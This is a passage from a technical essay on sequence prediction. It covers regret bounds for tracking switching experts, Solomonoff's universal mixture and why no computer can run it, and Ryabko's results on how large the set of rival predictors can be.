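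This agent's error rate has an upper limit of at most π(x) on every sequence. But the proven bound on its excess error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

The guarantee also covers only what a finite memory can find. Consider the string that lists all blocks of one bit, then all blocks of two bits, and so on:

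0 1 00 01 10 11 000 001 010 ...

A short program can print the sequence, but in the long run every finite pattern appears in it as often as in fair coin flips. Its finite-state predictability is 1/2, so an agent that guesses by tossing a coin in every round meets this benchmark.

### Rivals that may switch

On the doubling blocks, neither constant strategy does well, but a strategy that switched between them at the right times would make no errors. We can add such switching strategies to the class we compare the agent with. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2012) defines the regret in this case as the agent's excess loss over the best switching strategy chosen in hindsight.

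Ordinary exponential weights reacts too slowly to match such a rival. A predictor that has made 1,000 more errors than its competitor needs 1,000 more correct guesses than that competitor to catch up, whatever the learning rate. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves this with a small change called Fixed Share. After every round, the method takes a fraction α of each predictor's weight and divides it equally among the other predictors. No predictor's share of the total weight can then fall much below α/(N − 1), so any of them can recover quickly.

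This has the same effect as running exponential weights on every possible switching strategy, with starting weights that correspond to a switch with probability α before each round. But the agent needs only N weights. The bound for unequal weights therefore applies. For a rival that makes k switches in T rounds, with α = k/(T − 1) and a suitable learning rate, the regret is at most √((T/2) C), where

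C = ln N + k ln(N − 1) + (T − 1) H( k/(T − 1) )

and H(x) = x ln(1/x) + (1 − x) ln(1/(1 − x)). The first two terms are the cost of finding out which predictors the rival uses, and the last is the cost of finding out when it switches. Together they grow roughly like k log N + k log(T/k), the quantity that appears in Herbster and Warmuth's bounds.

The doubling blocks require only about log₂ T switches, because each block is twice as long as the last. For the two constant strategies, the bounds are:

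| Rounds | Switches | Bound on expected errors | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 | 707 | 7.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 10,600 | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 29 | 516,000 | 0.05% |

The best switching rival makes no errors here, so these are bounds on the agent's total errors. The agent's accuracy approaches 100% even though the frequency of 1s never converges and every predictor on its list is wrong at least a third of the time in the long run. In the game of 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.28, and the agent needs at most about 24 rounds to adjust after each switch.

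An agent that knew some switching strategy was perfect could do better still by using an extremely high learning rate. A predictor would then lose all its weight after one error and regain only the share α. The agent would copy the last bit with probability 1 − α and guess the opposite with probability α. It would expect about 27 errors in the 10,000 rounds. But on independent bits of which 70% are 1s, it would be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 30% for "always guess 1".

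The guarantee is useful only if switches are rare, because the regret per round is sure to vanish only if the number of switches per round, k/T, tends to zero. On 010101..., a predictor that switches between the two constant strategies must switch in every round to be always right. If the class allows this many switches, it contains a perfect predictor for every string, and no agent can match the best predictor on all of them. For the alternating string, it is better to add the alternating predictor to the list.

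Rivals often return to predictors they have used before, as on the doubling blocks. Suppose the two constant strategies are among 1,000 predictors. Fixed Share has to identify the next predictor from the other 999 at each of the 13 switches, which adds 13 × ln 999, or about 90, to C. Identifying the pair once would add only about 13. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) gives an algorithm that exploits such returns, with better bounds than earlier methods and a running time proportional to the number of predictors.

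### Expected regret and actual regret

A bound on expected regret allows for bad luck. If the bits do not depend on the agent's guesses, the agent's random choices are independent from round to round, and its actual number of errors is rarely far above the expected number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

√( (T/2) ln(1/δ) ).

For 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, this is about 152 errors. Adding the 59 errors of expected regret gives 211, so the agent has a 99% chance of making at most 211 more errors than the better of its two predictors. Feder and colleagues note that, for the infinite game, their result on error rates also holds with probability 1.

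Luck matters more when the source itself is random. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) studies an agent that predicts using a weighted average of possible sources. It measures regret against the optimal strategy for someone who knows the true source. If the true source has weight w in a countable class, an earlier result by Merhav and Feder implies that the expected regret per round under 0-1 loss is at most √(ln(1/w)/(2T)). For w = 1/2 and T = 10,000, this bound is again 0.6%.

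Frey and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual regret per round is below

2 √( ln(1/w) / (Tδ) ) + √( 8 ln(2/δ) / T ).

In the same example, with δ = 1%, the bound is about 23%, and reducing it to 2.3% takes a million rounds. This bound and the one for a fixed string both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but requiring more certainty (a smaller δ) loosens this one more, because its first term contains 1/√δ where the other has only the square root of a logarithm.

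They also show that a general bound of this form cannot replace 1/√δ with a lower power of 1/δ without further assumptions. Their proof uses a problem in which the regret is usually zero but has a non-negligible chance of being close to 1 per round. A simple example is a source whose first bit is 1 with probability 1%, and which then produces only 1s. Suppose the agent is right about everything else, but after an initial 1 it gives every later 1 a probability of 49%. It then guesses 0 in every round and is always wrong. The regret in those runs is close to 1 per round, but the expected regret is small because they occur only 1% of the time.

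In 4,000 simulated runs on a source that depended on the last three bits, the average regret and its upper quantiles both came close to zero, though the quantiles took longer. The new bounds give no extra information for a fixed string, because the agent does not randomise. Its regret is then the same in every run, so the expected regret equals the actual regret.

### Are the rivals worth matching?

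Low regret means that an agent does not do much worse than the best predictor in a given set, which is worth little if that predictor is poor. On the binary digits of pi, an agent that guesses by tossing a coin probably does about as well as the better of two constant strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, but a predictor with a program for pi makes no errors.

The practical reply to this objection is to add better predictors to the set. Squaring the number of predictors raises the regret bound by only about 41%, so the agent can include a program for pi, rules for copying and alternating, and thousands of other ideas that will probably fail. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues observe that most strings look random to both the agent and the predictors, as long as there are not too many predictors. The difficult strings have a pattern that one predictor exploits, and the agent has to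 find that predictor quickly. Computation is a larger problem than regret, because the agent has to run every predictor in every round.

Requiring average regret to tend to zero can also be too strict. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) shows that even an optimal predictor can fail to meet this requirement if the agent may have to wait arbitrarily long to learn the outcomes. For example, suppose the bits come in blocks of length 1, 10, 100 and so on. Each block is all 0s or all 1s, depending on a fair coin flip, and the agent learns the result only at the end of the block. No predictor can have an expected accuracy above one half. But the latest block always makes up about 90% of the rounds so far, so at the end of each block one of the constant strategies has been right at least 90% of the time. An agent that guesses at random is therefore optimal, yet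 has an expected regret of at least 0.4 points per round at the end of each block. The paper's own algorithm avoids this problem by comparing predictors only on sparse subsequences of their predictions, but its guarantee requires an optimal predictor on the list, and the bounds on how long it takes to converge are very weak.

In the ordinary bit-prediction game, the agent sees each bit immediately, and the choice is mainly between two kinds of guarantee. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2003) contrasts regret bounds like those above with bounds for an agent that assumes its class contains the true source. Regret bounds hold on every sequence, but there are always predictors outside the class that do significantly better. If the true source belongs to the class, no predictor, even outside the class, has a significantly lower expected loss than an agent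 that uses a weighted average of the possible sources. This second guarantee holds only in expectation.

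## Solomonoff's mixture of all computable predictors

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted average of all computable forecasters, giving shorter programs more weight. This mixture has one guarantee for computable sources and another for arbitrary strings, and neither requires the bits to converge. But no computer can calculate its forecasts, and the guarantee for arbitrary strings limits its log loss, not the number of wrong guesses.

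### Building the mixture

A forecaster gives every finite string a probability, which is the product of its forecasts for the bits in the string. Let μ_i(x) be the probability that forecaster i gives to the string x, and let w_i be its starting weight. The weights are positive and add up to at most 1. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + w_3 μ_3(x) + ...

and forecasts a 1 after x with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

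Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* explains that the agent can also work round by round. It averages the predictors' forecasts using the current weights. After seeing the bit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The exponential weights algorithm updates the weights in the same way under log loss if η = ln 2, but it picks one predictor at random instead of averaging the forecasts.

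Suppose there are only three forecasters. One always forecasts 1/2 and has weight 1/2. One is certain that every bit is 0, and one is certain that the bits alternate, starting with 0. These two have weight 1/4 each. On the string 0101, the mixture does as follows:

| Round | Weight of "fair coin" | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "alternate" | Bit | Mixture's probability for that bit | Total log loss |
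|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 | 1.83 |

If the bits go on alternating, the total loss never reaches 2. The alternating forecaster gives the string probability 1 and has a starting weight of 1/4, so the mixture always gives it a probability above 1/4. In general, a sum without negative terms is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

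ξ(x) ≥ w_i μ_i(x) for every forecaster i and every string x.

All the guarantees below follow from this inequality.

For the mixture of all computable forecasters, the usual weights are w_i = 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program for forecaster i. A forecaster whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. If we choose each bit by tossing a coin, the probability of producing forecaster i's shortest program is 2^(−K(i)). No series of tosses can produce two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

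Hutter (2007) argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that other weights, even ones that favour particular forecasters, cannot do much better than 2^(−K(i)). If a short program can compute the other weights, none of them exceeds 2^(−K(i)) by more than a constant factor.

### At most a constant number of extra bits

Since total log loss is minus the logarithm of a string's probability, taking logarithms in the inequality gives

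L_ξ(x) ≤ L_i(x) + K(i),

where L_ξ and L_i are the total log losses of the mixture and of forecaster i. This holds for every string, even one that an opponent chooses after seeing the forecasts. Against a rival with a 100-bit program, the mixture's regret is at most 100 bits after a thousand rounds and still at most 100 bits after a billion. The regret bounds for 0-1 loss in the previous section grow in proportion to √T.

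A constant bound on total loss is unusual. Laplace's rule, for example, does not have one. It gives a string of n 1s a probability of 1/(n + 1), so its total loss is log₂(n + 1), which is about 20 bits after a million rounds and keeps growing. The mixture's loss on the same string stays below a fixed number of bits, because "always 1" has a short program.

Hutter connects this with the problem of confirming a general law, such as that all ravens are black. After n 1s, Laplace's rule gives k further 1s a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This falls to zero as k grows, so for any n the rule gives probability 1 to a 0 appearing eventually. The mixture's probability that all the remaining bits are 1s approaches 1 as n grows.

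The guarantee also extends to some forecasters that no program can compute, such as one that always gives heads the same uncomputable probability. On any string of n bits, Laplace's rule loses at most log₂(n + 1) bits more than the best constant forecast, whether or not that forecast is computable. Laplace's rule has a short program, so the mixture loses at most log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant more than the best constant forecast.

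### A sequence with a 500-bit description

Suppose a 500-bit program prints the sequence. A forecaster that runs this program and assigns probability 1 to each bit it prints loses nothing. Its weight in the mixture is about 2^(−500), ignoring the few extra bits needed to turn the program into a forecaster. The mixture therefore loses at most about 500 bits in total, however long the game lasts.

Suppose the agent always guesses the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability. When the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. The agent can therefore make at most about 500 wrong guesses in total.

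Learning by enumeration also makes finitely many errors on such a sequence, but its error bound is far larger. If the list is ordered by program length, up to about 2^500 programs may come before the right one, and each could cause an error. The mixture does better for the same reason as following the majority of the predictors that have not yet been wrong. If the mixture contains only deterministic forecasters, every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

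No predictor can improve much on 500 for all sequences of this complexity. Any sequence of 500 arbitrary bits followed by 0s forever has a program only slightly longer than 500 bits, which contains the first 500 bits and an instruction to continue with 0s. Averaged over all such sequences, every predictor makes 250 errors in the first 500 rounds.

Short programs generate the digits of pi, the blocks of doubling length and the string that contradicts average decision theory. The mixture therefore predicts each of them with finitely many errors, even though none of them converges.

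The bound does not determine when the errors happen. Hutter proves that, on the string 1111..., the mixture's probability of a 0 after n 1s is 2^(−K(n)) to within a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. For most n this is at most 1/n, but it is much larger when n has a short description, such as 2^20 (1,048,576). A short program can print 2^20 1s and then a 0, so the mixture gives a 0 a higher probability there than after a typical number of 1s of about the same size. The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so they cannot be large very often.

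The bound can also be far too loose once the agent has some data. Hutter's example is a sequence that repeats the same image forever, where the shortest description of the image has a million bits. The total bound allows almost a million errors. But after the first image, the very short program "repeat what you have seen" predicts the rest. Hutter proves a bound on future errors that depends on how much information the data already contain about the source, and in this example it allows only a few.

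### When the source is a computable distribution

Suppose the bits are random and a program can compute their true probabilities. Before round t, let p_t be the true probability of a 1 and q_t the mixture's forecast, both given the bits so far. The expected log loss in that round is lowest for the forecast p_t. A forecast of q_t costs at least

(2/ln 2) × (p_t − q_t)²

extra bits in expectation. The true source is one of the forecasters, so the total extra loss is at most K(μ), the length of its shortest program. Therefore

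expected sum over all rounds of (p_t − q_t)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

An infinite sum of such terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a source with a 500-bit program, the sum is at most 173, and the expected number of rounds over the whole infinite game in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 17,300.

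Only the difference between q_t and p_t has to converge to zero. The true probability of a 1 could alternate for ever between 0.9 and 0.2, in blocks that are each twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s would never settle, but the forecasts would still approach 0.9 in the 0.9 blocks and 0.2 in the 0.2 blocks.

Guessing the likelier bit also works well here. Let L be the expected number of errors of an agent that knows the source. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that the mixture's expected number of errors is at most

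L + D + √(4LD + D²), with D = K(μ) ln 2.

For example, if the source has a 20-bit program and the informed agent makes 100 errors on average in a million rounds, the mixture makes at most about 90 more on average. An older bound by Merhav and Feder, which Hutter gives as √(2nD) for n rounds, does not depend on how predictable the source is. In this example it limits the additional errors to about 5,300 on average.

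Hutter shows that the convergence bound still applies, with a larger constant, when the source is outside the class, provided that the class contains a distribution close enough to it. A distribution is close enough if its total expected log loss never exceeds the source's by more than some fixed number of bits.

Averaging over many programs is needed when the source is random. A simpler method uses only the shortest program whose output begins with the string x, and gives x the probability 2^(−length of that program). These probabilities are very close to Solomonoff's, but a forecast is a ratio of two of them, and small discrepancies can change the ratio a lot. *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity* (Hutter, 2003) proves that the simpler method learns every computable sequence, but that its forecasts can fail to converge if the source is random.

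### Low log loss with many wrong guesses

For arbitrary strings, a small log-loss regret does not guarantee a small number of wrong guesses. Laplace's rule on 010101... is a simple example. The agent guesses the bit that the rule considers more likely, and guesses 1 in a tie. The rule's forecasts for a 1 are

1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, ...

The agent therefore guesses 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and, like Schurz's majority rule, is wrong in every round. An agent that always guessed 1 would be right in half the rounds.

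Yet Laplace's rule does well by log loss. After 10,000 rounds, it has lost about 10,006.3 bits, while the best constant forecast, 1/2, has lost 10,000. The rule's regret against the constant forecasts is about 6 bits, while the agent's regret against the constant guesses is 5,000 errors. If a forecast is just below 1/2 when it should be just above, the log loss hardly increases, but the guess is wrong instead of right.

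The universal mixture avoids this mistake on 010101..., which has a short program, but makes it on its own diagonal string, in which every bit is the opposite of the agent's guess. The mixture never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least n bits in n rounds. By the regret bound, a computable forecaster with a program of K bits must then lose at least n − K bits on this string, which is at most K bits fewer than a fair coin loses.

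It follows that half the bits are 1s in the long run. If the share of 1s kept returning to, say, 60%, a forecaster that always says 0.6 would have lost an average of only about 0.97 bits per round by those times, which the bound rules out. "Always guess 1" is therefore right in about half the rounds, while the agent that follows the mixture is wrong in all of them. The mixture's forecasts always favour the wrong bit, but they get closer and closer to 1/2, and its log loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's.

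Log loss limits errors when some computable forecaster predicts well. If an agent guesses the likelier bit, each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its log loss, so it makes at most L_i(x) + K(i) errors. For example, if a forecaster with a 100-bit program has a log loss of 1,000 bits over 10,000 rounds, the agent makes at most 1,100 errors. If the best forecaster loses nearly one bit per round, the agent could be wrong in almost every round without exceeding the bound.

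Randomising the guess in proportion to the forecast avoids the failure on the diagonal string, but it causes needless errors when one bit is more likely. The agent can instead get a guarantee about errors on arbitrary strings by applying exponential weights to all computable predictors, with 0-1 loss and the same starting weights. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for log loss. Relative to a predictor with a 500-bit program, the bound from the previous section is about 123,000 extra errors in a million rounds, compared with 500 extra bits of log loss.

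### Why no computer can run it

Putnam's argument shows that no computable mixture can have these guarantees. If the mixture were computable, its diagonal string would be too, so the guarantees would cover a string that the mixture fails to predict. As with learning by enumeration, the practical obstacle is that no program can list all the computable forecasters and nothing else, because it would have to leave out the programs that never finish computing a forecast.

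In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin published a solution that includes the programs that get stuck. Their probabilities for x0 and x1 can add up to less than their probability for x, and the difference is the chance that no further bit appears. Levin required only that a program can approximate these probabilities from below, with estimates that never decrease. A program can list all members of this larger class, and their mixture also belongs to the class.

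Let M(x) be the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when its program is an endless series of coin tosses. Hutter notes that M equals Levin's mixture up to a constant factor, so the regret bounds change only by a constant number of bits. He also points out that the earlier result that all predictors have the same average does not apply here, because it gives equal weight to all strings. Here the coin tosses determine a program, so strings that many short programs print are more likely.

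But the agent needs forecasts, and a forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Increasing estimates of both numbers do not give increasing estimates of the ratio. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, another program could proceed as follows:

1. Print 1s until the estimate shows that the forecast for another 1 is above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the mixture learns the sequence 1111....
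2. Print a 0.
3. Go back to step 1. The forecast for a 1 must again rise above 1/2, because the bits so far followed by 1s for ever are also a computable sequence.

The string would be computable, yet it would contain infinitely many 0s, each of which the mixture considered less likely than a 1. This is impossible, because the mixture's total log loss on a computable string is finite. A program can still produce estimates that converge to the forecast, but each estimate may be worse than the one before, and the agent never knows how close the current one is.

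An agent that must answer before the next bit arrives has to stop this calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the agent is an ordinary computable predictor, so some computable string contradicts it. If no program can make that decision, the agent cannot carry out the method. Sterkenburg adds that a more powerful computer, such as one that could recognise programs that get stuck, would not solve the problem, because the diagonal argument would apply again to the predictors it could run.

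### Which universal computer?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K(i) by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. But the translator can be long, and if it has 1,000 bits, the bound of 500 errors becomes 1,500.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers an agent that has seen ten 0s. In a normal programming language, the program "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever", so one would expect the mixture to forecast another 0. But on some machines, called "gruesome", the second program is shorter and the mixture forecasts a 1. (The name comes from Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.) If the next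 bit is 0, the second program is ruled out, but on another machine the shorter program could be one that switches to 1s after eleven 0s, or after a million.

The standard reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. For any two versions of the mixture, each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, once each version's probabilities are adjusted to add up to 1, their forecasts converge to each other with probability 1 according to either version.

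Neth notes that this does not help an agent that has seen only a few bits. Sterkenburg points out that for two fixed machines, the difference in description length per bit tends to zero as the string grows. But for any fixed string, one can choose two machines whose description lengths differ by as much as one likes.

Hutter accepts that predictions for short strings can be arbitrary. He suggests giving the mixture all our scientific knowledge before the data, so that it never predicts from a short string. The choice between any two reasonable machines should then affect the predictions less, but someone still has to judge which machines are reasonable.

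Advocates often present the mixture as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the mixture predicts well. The inequality holds for any positive weights, and it implies that the forecasts converge. One can also define the same class of predictors without referring to program length. Program length does determine the size of the bounds, but only up to a constant that depends on the machine.

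### Random sequences on which the forecasts do not converge

The forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, so there can still be sequences on which they do not. Martin-Löf's definition of randomness gives a precise way to ask whether all these exceptions have a pattern, as a fair coin that always comes up heads does. It counts a sequence as random for a given source if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Hutter uses an equivalent condition, that the probability M assigns to the bits so far never exceeds a fixed constant times the probability the source assigns to them. By this condition, the diagonal string of M is random for a fair coin.

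In 2003, Hutter wrote that it was an open question whether the forecasts converge on every random sequence, and that an earlier proof was incomplete. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik settled the question in 2007 by showing that the forecasts of some versions of the mixture fail to converge on some random sequences.

Such a failure adds little to the mixture's total log loss. If a sequence is random for a fair coin, Hutter's condition implies that the mixture's total log loss is at most a constant below the coin's, and the regret bound implies that it is at most a constant above. The mixture's forecasts can stray from 1/2 infinitely often, but their gains and losses relative to the coin must nearly cancel.

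Sterkenburg also reports that for any two versions of the mixture, there is a sequence on which their forecasts never converge to each other. Neth does not count this against Solomonoff in particular, because Bayesian convergence theorems in general allow exceptions with probability zero. An agent that wants a guarantee on every string therefore has only the bound on total log loss.

### Neth's dilemma

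Defenders of the mixture answer its dependence on the choice of machine by pointing out that all versions converge. They answer its incomputability by recommending computable approximations, such as ones that limit how long each program may run. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations need not converge to each other.

By the same diagonal argument, any approximation that an agent can use and that gives proper probabilities assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies in both directions.

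A simple case with the same structure has two computable predictors, one that always forecasts 1/2 and one that is certain every bit is 0. The first gives the infinite sequence 0000... probability zero, and the second gives it probability 1. If the bits are all 0s, their probabilities that the next bit is 0 stay at 1/2 and 1 forever. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart which shows that disagreement can even grow. If one predictor gives some event a positive probability and another gives it probability zero, the first must consider it possible that shared data will drive the two towards maximal disagreement.

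If we accepted only approximations that assign probability zero to the same events, they would all rule out the same computable sequences in advance. But the mixture was meant to assume nothing beyond computability.

Neth also considers the objection that an agent's real probabilities could be those of the mixture, and that it would use the approximations only to estimate them, much as someone might use 3.14 for pi. He replies that this works only if an agent can have uncomputable probabilities. He finds it plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only computable ones.

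### A standard to approximate?

Solomonoff called the mixture a "gold standard" for prediction. In March 2026, Sterkenburg compared this idea to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The mixture of computable forecasters comes close to this goal under log loss, because it does well whenever some computable forecaster does. But the mixture is not computable, so it is not an available method if only computable methods count.

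Levin's larger class does not solve this problem. One can claim at most that the mixture is optimal among forecasters whose string probabilities a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg sees no natural reason to identify these with the possible methods of prediction. If we drop the requirement that a method be computable, he prefers the simpler mixture over computable distributions, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

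Sterkenburg also thinks the advice to approximate the mixture has almost no content. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice rules out no computable predictor until someone chooses a machine, and the theory does not favour any machine. Hutter observes that practical approximations, including standard compression programs such as Lempel-Ziv, have succeeded on many problems. In Sterkenburg's view, explaining these successes requires finding out what each method assumes and which data those assumptions suit.

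The inequality also holds for mixtures of smaller sets of forecasters. If a program can list and run the forecasters in a set, their mixture is computable, and its regret against each member is still at most log(1/w), where w is that member's weight. Neth's argument shows that no computable mixture can cover every computable pattern, but it does not establish how much a computable mixture can cover.

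## How large the set of rival predictors can be

If computation is ignored, a mixture has constant log-loss regret against every forecaster on a list, even an infinite one. Many classes are too large to list, such as the constant forecasters, which include one for every real number between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule still has sublinear regret against every constant forecaster. But no agent has sublinear regret against the class of all forecasters, because every agent loses at least one bit per round on some string that another forecaster predicts perfectly.

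### Counting the strings a forecaster can predict

An agent cannot match every class of predictors because the probabilities it gives to strings of a given length must add up to 1. If the agent loses at most αn bits on a string of n bits, it gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−αn), so there are at most 2^(αn) such strings. For example, it can keep its loss to 50 bits or fewer on at most 2^50 of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits. If the members of a class together predict far more than 2^(αn) strings, the agent cannot match all of them.

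Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, derives an exact criterion for when some agent can match every member of the set on every infinite string. It uses Hausdorff dimension, a measure of size that is 1 for the set of all bit strings, 0 for any countable set, and about 0.918 for the strings whose share of 1s tends to 1/3. Such an agent exists if and only if, for each α between 0 and 1, the strings on which the best member loses at most α bits per round form a set of dimension at most α. The criterion compares the lower limits of the average losses, a weaker standard than sublinear regret.

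### Three goals for the same class

Ryabko lets a random source produce the bits. A fixed string is the special case of a source that is certain of every bit. An agent's excess loss is its expected log loss minus that of someone who knows the source's probabilities. The agent can then have one of three goals:

- *Realizable case.* The source belongs to the class, and the agent's excess loss per round should tend to zero.
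- *Middle case.* The source can be anything that some member of the class predicts with an excess loss per round that tends to zero. The agent's should then tend to zero too.
- *Non-realizable case.* The source can be anything, and in the long run the agent's average loss should be no higher than that of any member.

Some classes of forecasters allow an agent to succeed in the realizable case but not in the non-realizable case. Suppose the class has one forecaster for each infinite string t. It gives the next bit of t a probability of 2/3 for as long as the data agree with t, and forecasts 1/2 after the first disagreement. In the realizable case, an agent can forecast 1/2 in every round. Each bit departs from t with probability 1/3 until one does, so the source soon becomes a fair coin, and the agent's total expected excess loss is only about a quarter of a bit. In the non-realizable case,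 every agent loses at least 1 bit per round on some string t, while the forecaster for that string loses only log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits per round.

For two important classes, the goals that some agent can reach are:

| Class | Realizable case | Middle case | Non-realizable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finite-memory sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All stationary sources | Yes | No | No |

### Why an agent can match every finite memory

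A source has finite memory if its probabilities for the next bit depend only on the last k bits, for some k. A table of 2^k probabilities describes such a source. There are too many of these tables to list, but the ones that contain only rational probabilities can be listed, and every other table is close to one of them.

For example, forecasting 0.7 instead of 1/√2 ≈ 0.70711 adds at most 0.015 bits of loss per round on any string, and forecasting 0.7071 adds at most 0.00002. A mixture of the listed forecasters has constant regret against each of them, so its regret per round against the forecaster that uses 1/√2 is at most 0.00002 in the long run. The same argument gives every smaller positive bound, so the upper limit of this regret per round is at most zero.

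An agent can sometimes succeed without such approximations. For example, a class might contain one forecaster for each infinite string in which, for every n, fewer than √n of the first n bits are 0s, with each forecaster certain of its own string. This class is uncountable, and no two of its forecasters are close. But an agent that gives a 0 in round n a probability of 1/(n + 1) loses fewer than 20,000 bits in the first million rounds on any of these strings, and its average loss per round tends to zero.

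### Why no agent can match every stationary forecaster

A source is stationary if each pattern of bits has the same probability at every position in the sequence. The next bit from such a source may depend on the entire past. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) describes Boris Ryabko's 1988 solution to the realizable case. The solution mixes versions of Laplace's rule, one for each memory length k, and each version keeps separate counts for every context of k bits.

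On arbitrary strings this does not work, because for every string x there is a stationary source that predicts x almost perfectly. Ryabko's construction resembles someone who reads x aloud and keeps losing their place. After reading bit j, the reader goes on to the next bit with probability

j² / (j + 1)²

and otherwise starts again from the first bit. The probability of going on is 1/4 after the first bit and 4/9 after the second, but over 98% after the hundredth. An average run lasts only π²/6 ≈ 1.64 bits. Because this is finite, the process has a stationary version, which is like tuning in long after the reading began. At that moment, the reader is at the first bit with probability 0.61.

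The probability that the reader is at the first bit and then reads n bits of x without a restart is 0.61/n². Used as a forecaster, the process therefore loses at most 2 log₂ n + 0.72 bits on x, or about 41 bits in a million rounds. On some string, the agent loses at least 1 bit per round while a stationary forecaster's average loss tends to zero. This rules out even the middle goal, as Ryabko conjectured in 2010. His proof that year used a constant restart probability of 1/3, so the forecaster lost 0.585 bits per round on x, which rules out only the non-realizable goal.

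The realizable goal can still be met because the reader is certain to restart eventually. Used as a source, the process produces all of x with probability zero, so an agent can predict the process well and still do badly on x.

### When the average loss cannot vanish

If an agent cannot reach even the realizable goal, it can try to minimize its worst-case loss. The minimax loss V of a class is the lowest long-run excess loss per round that agents can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, on every source in the class. V is 0 for the stationary sources and 1 for the class of all strings.

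A source that changes abruptly can have a minimax loss in between. Suppose each bit is an independent toss of a biased coin whose bias may change to any other value in up to a share α of the rounds. These changes can stay equally frequent for ever, whereas they become rarer with blocks of doubling length. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) gives the minimax loss as α(1 − ½ log₂ α), which is 0.043 for α = 1%.

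This figure is too low, because it includes the cost of learning each new bias but not the cost of finding out when the changes happen. If every bias is 0 or 1, the source produces solid blocks of 0s and 1s, and there are about 2^(h(α)n) such strings of length n, where

h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).

V is at least h(1%) ≈ 0.081 by the counting argument. A mixture over all possible positions of the changes loses at most 0.081 + 0.043 = 0.124 bits per round, so V lies between 0.081 and 0.124.

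In the realizable case, some mixture of countably many members always attains the minimax loss, whatever the class. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) proves a stronger result. For any predictor ρ, there is a mixture over the class whose expected loss on every source in the class is at most

8 log₂ n + O(log log n)

bits higher than ρ's. The main term is about 160 bits after a million rounds.

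The proof balances each member's weight against its advantage over ρ. Suppose a source typically produces strings of length n to which it assigns 2^(a·n) times the probability that ρ does. Then ρ gives the set of these strings a total probability of about 2^(−a·n), so at most about 2^(a·n) such sets can exist without overlapping. Ryabko picks one member for each set and gives it a weight of about 2^(−a·n). This weight adds about a·n bits to the loss, which matches the member's advantage over ρ on those strings. Repeating this for every length and every size of advantage still gives a countable list.

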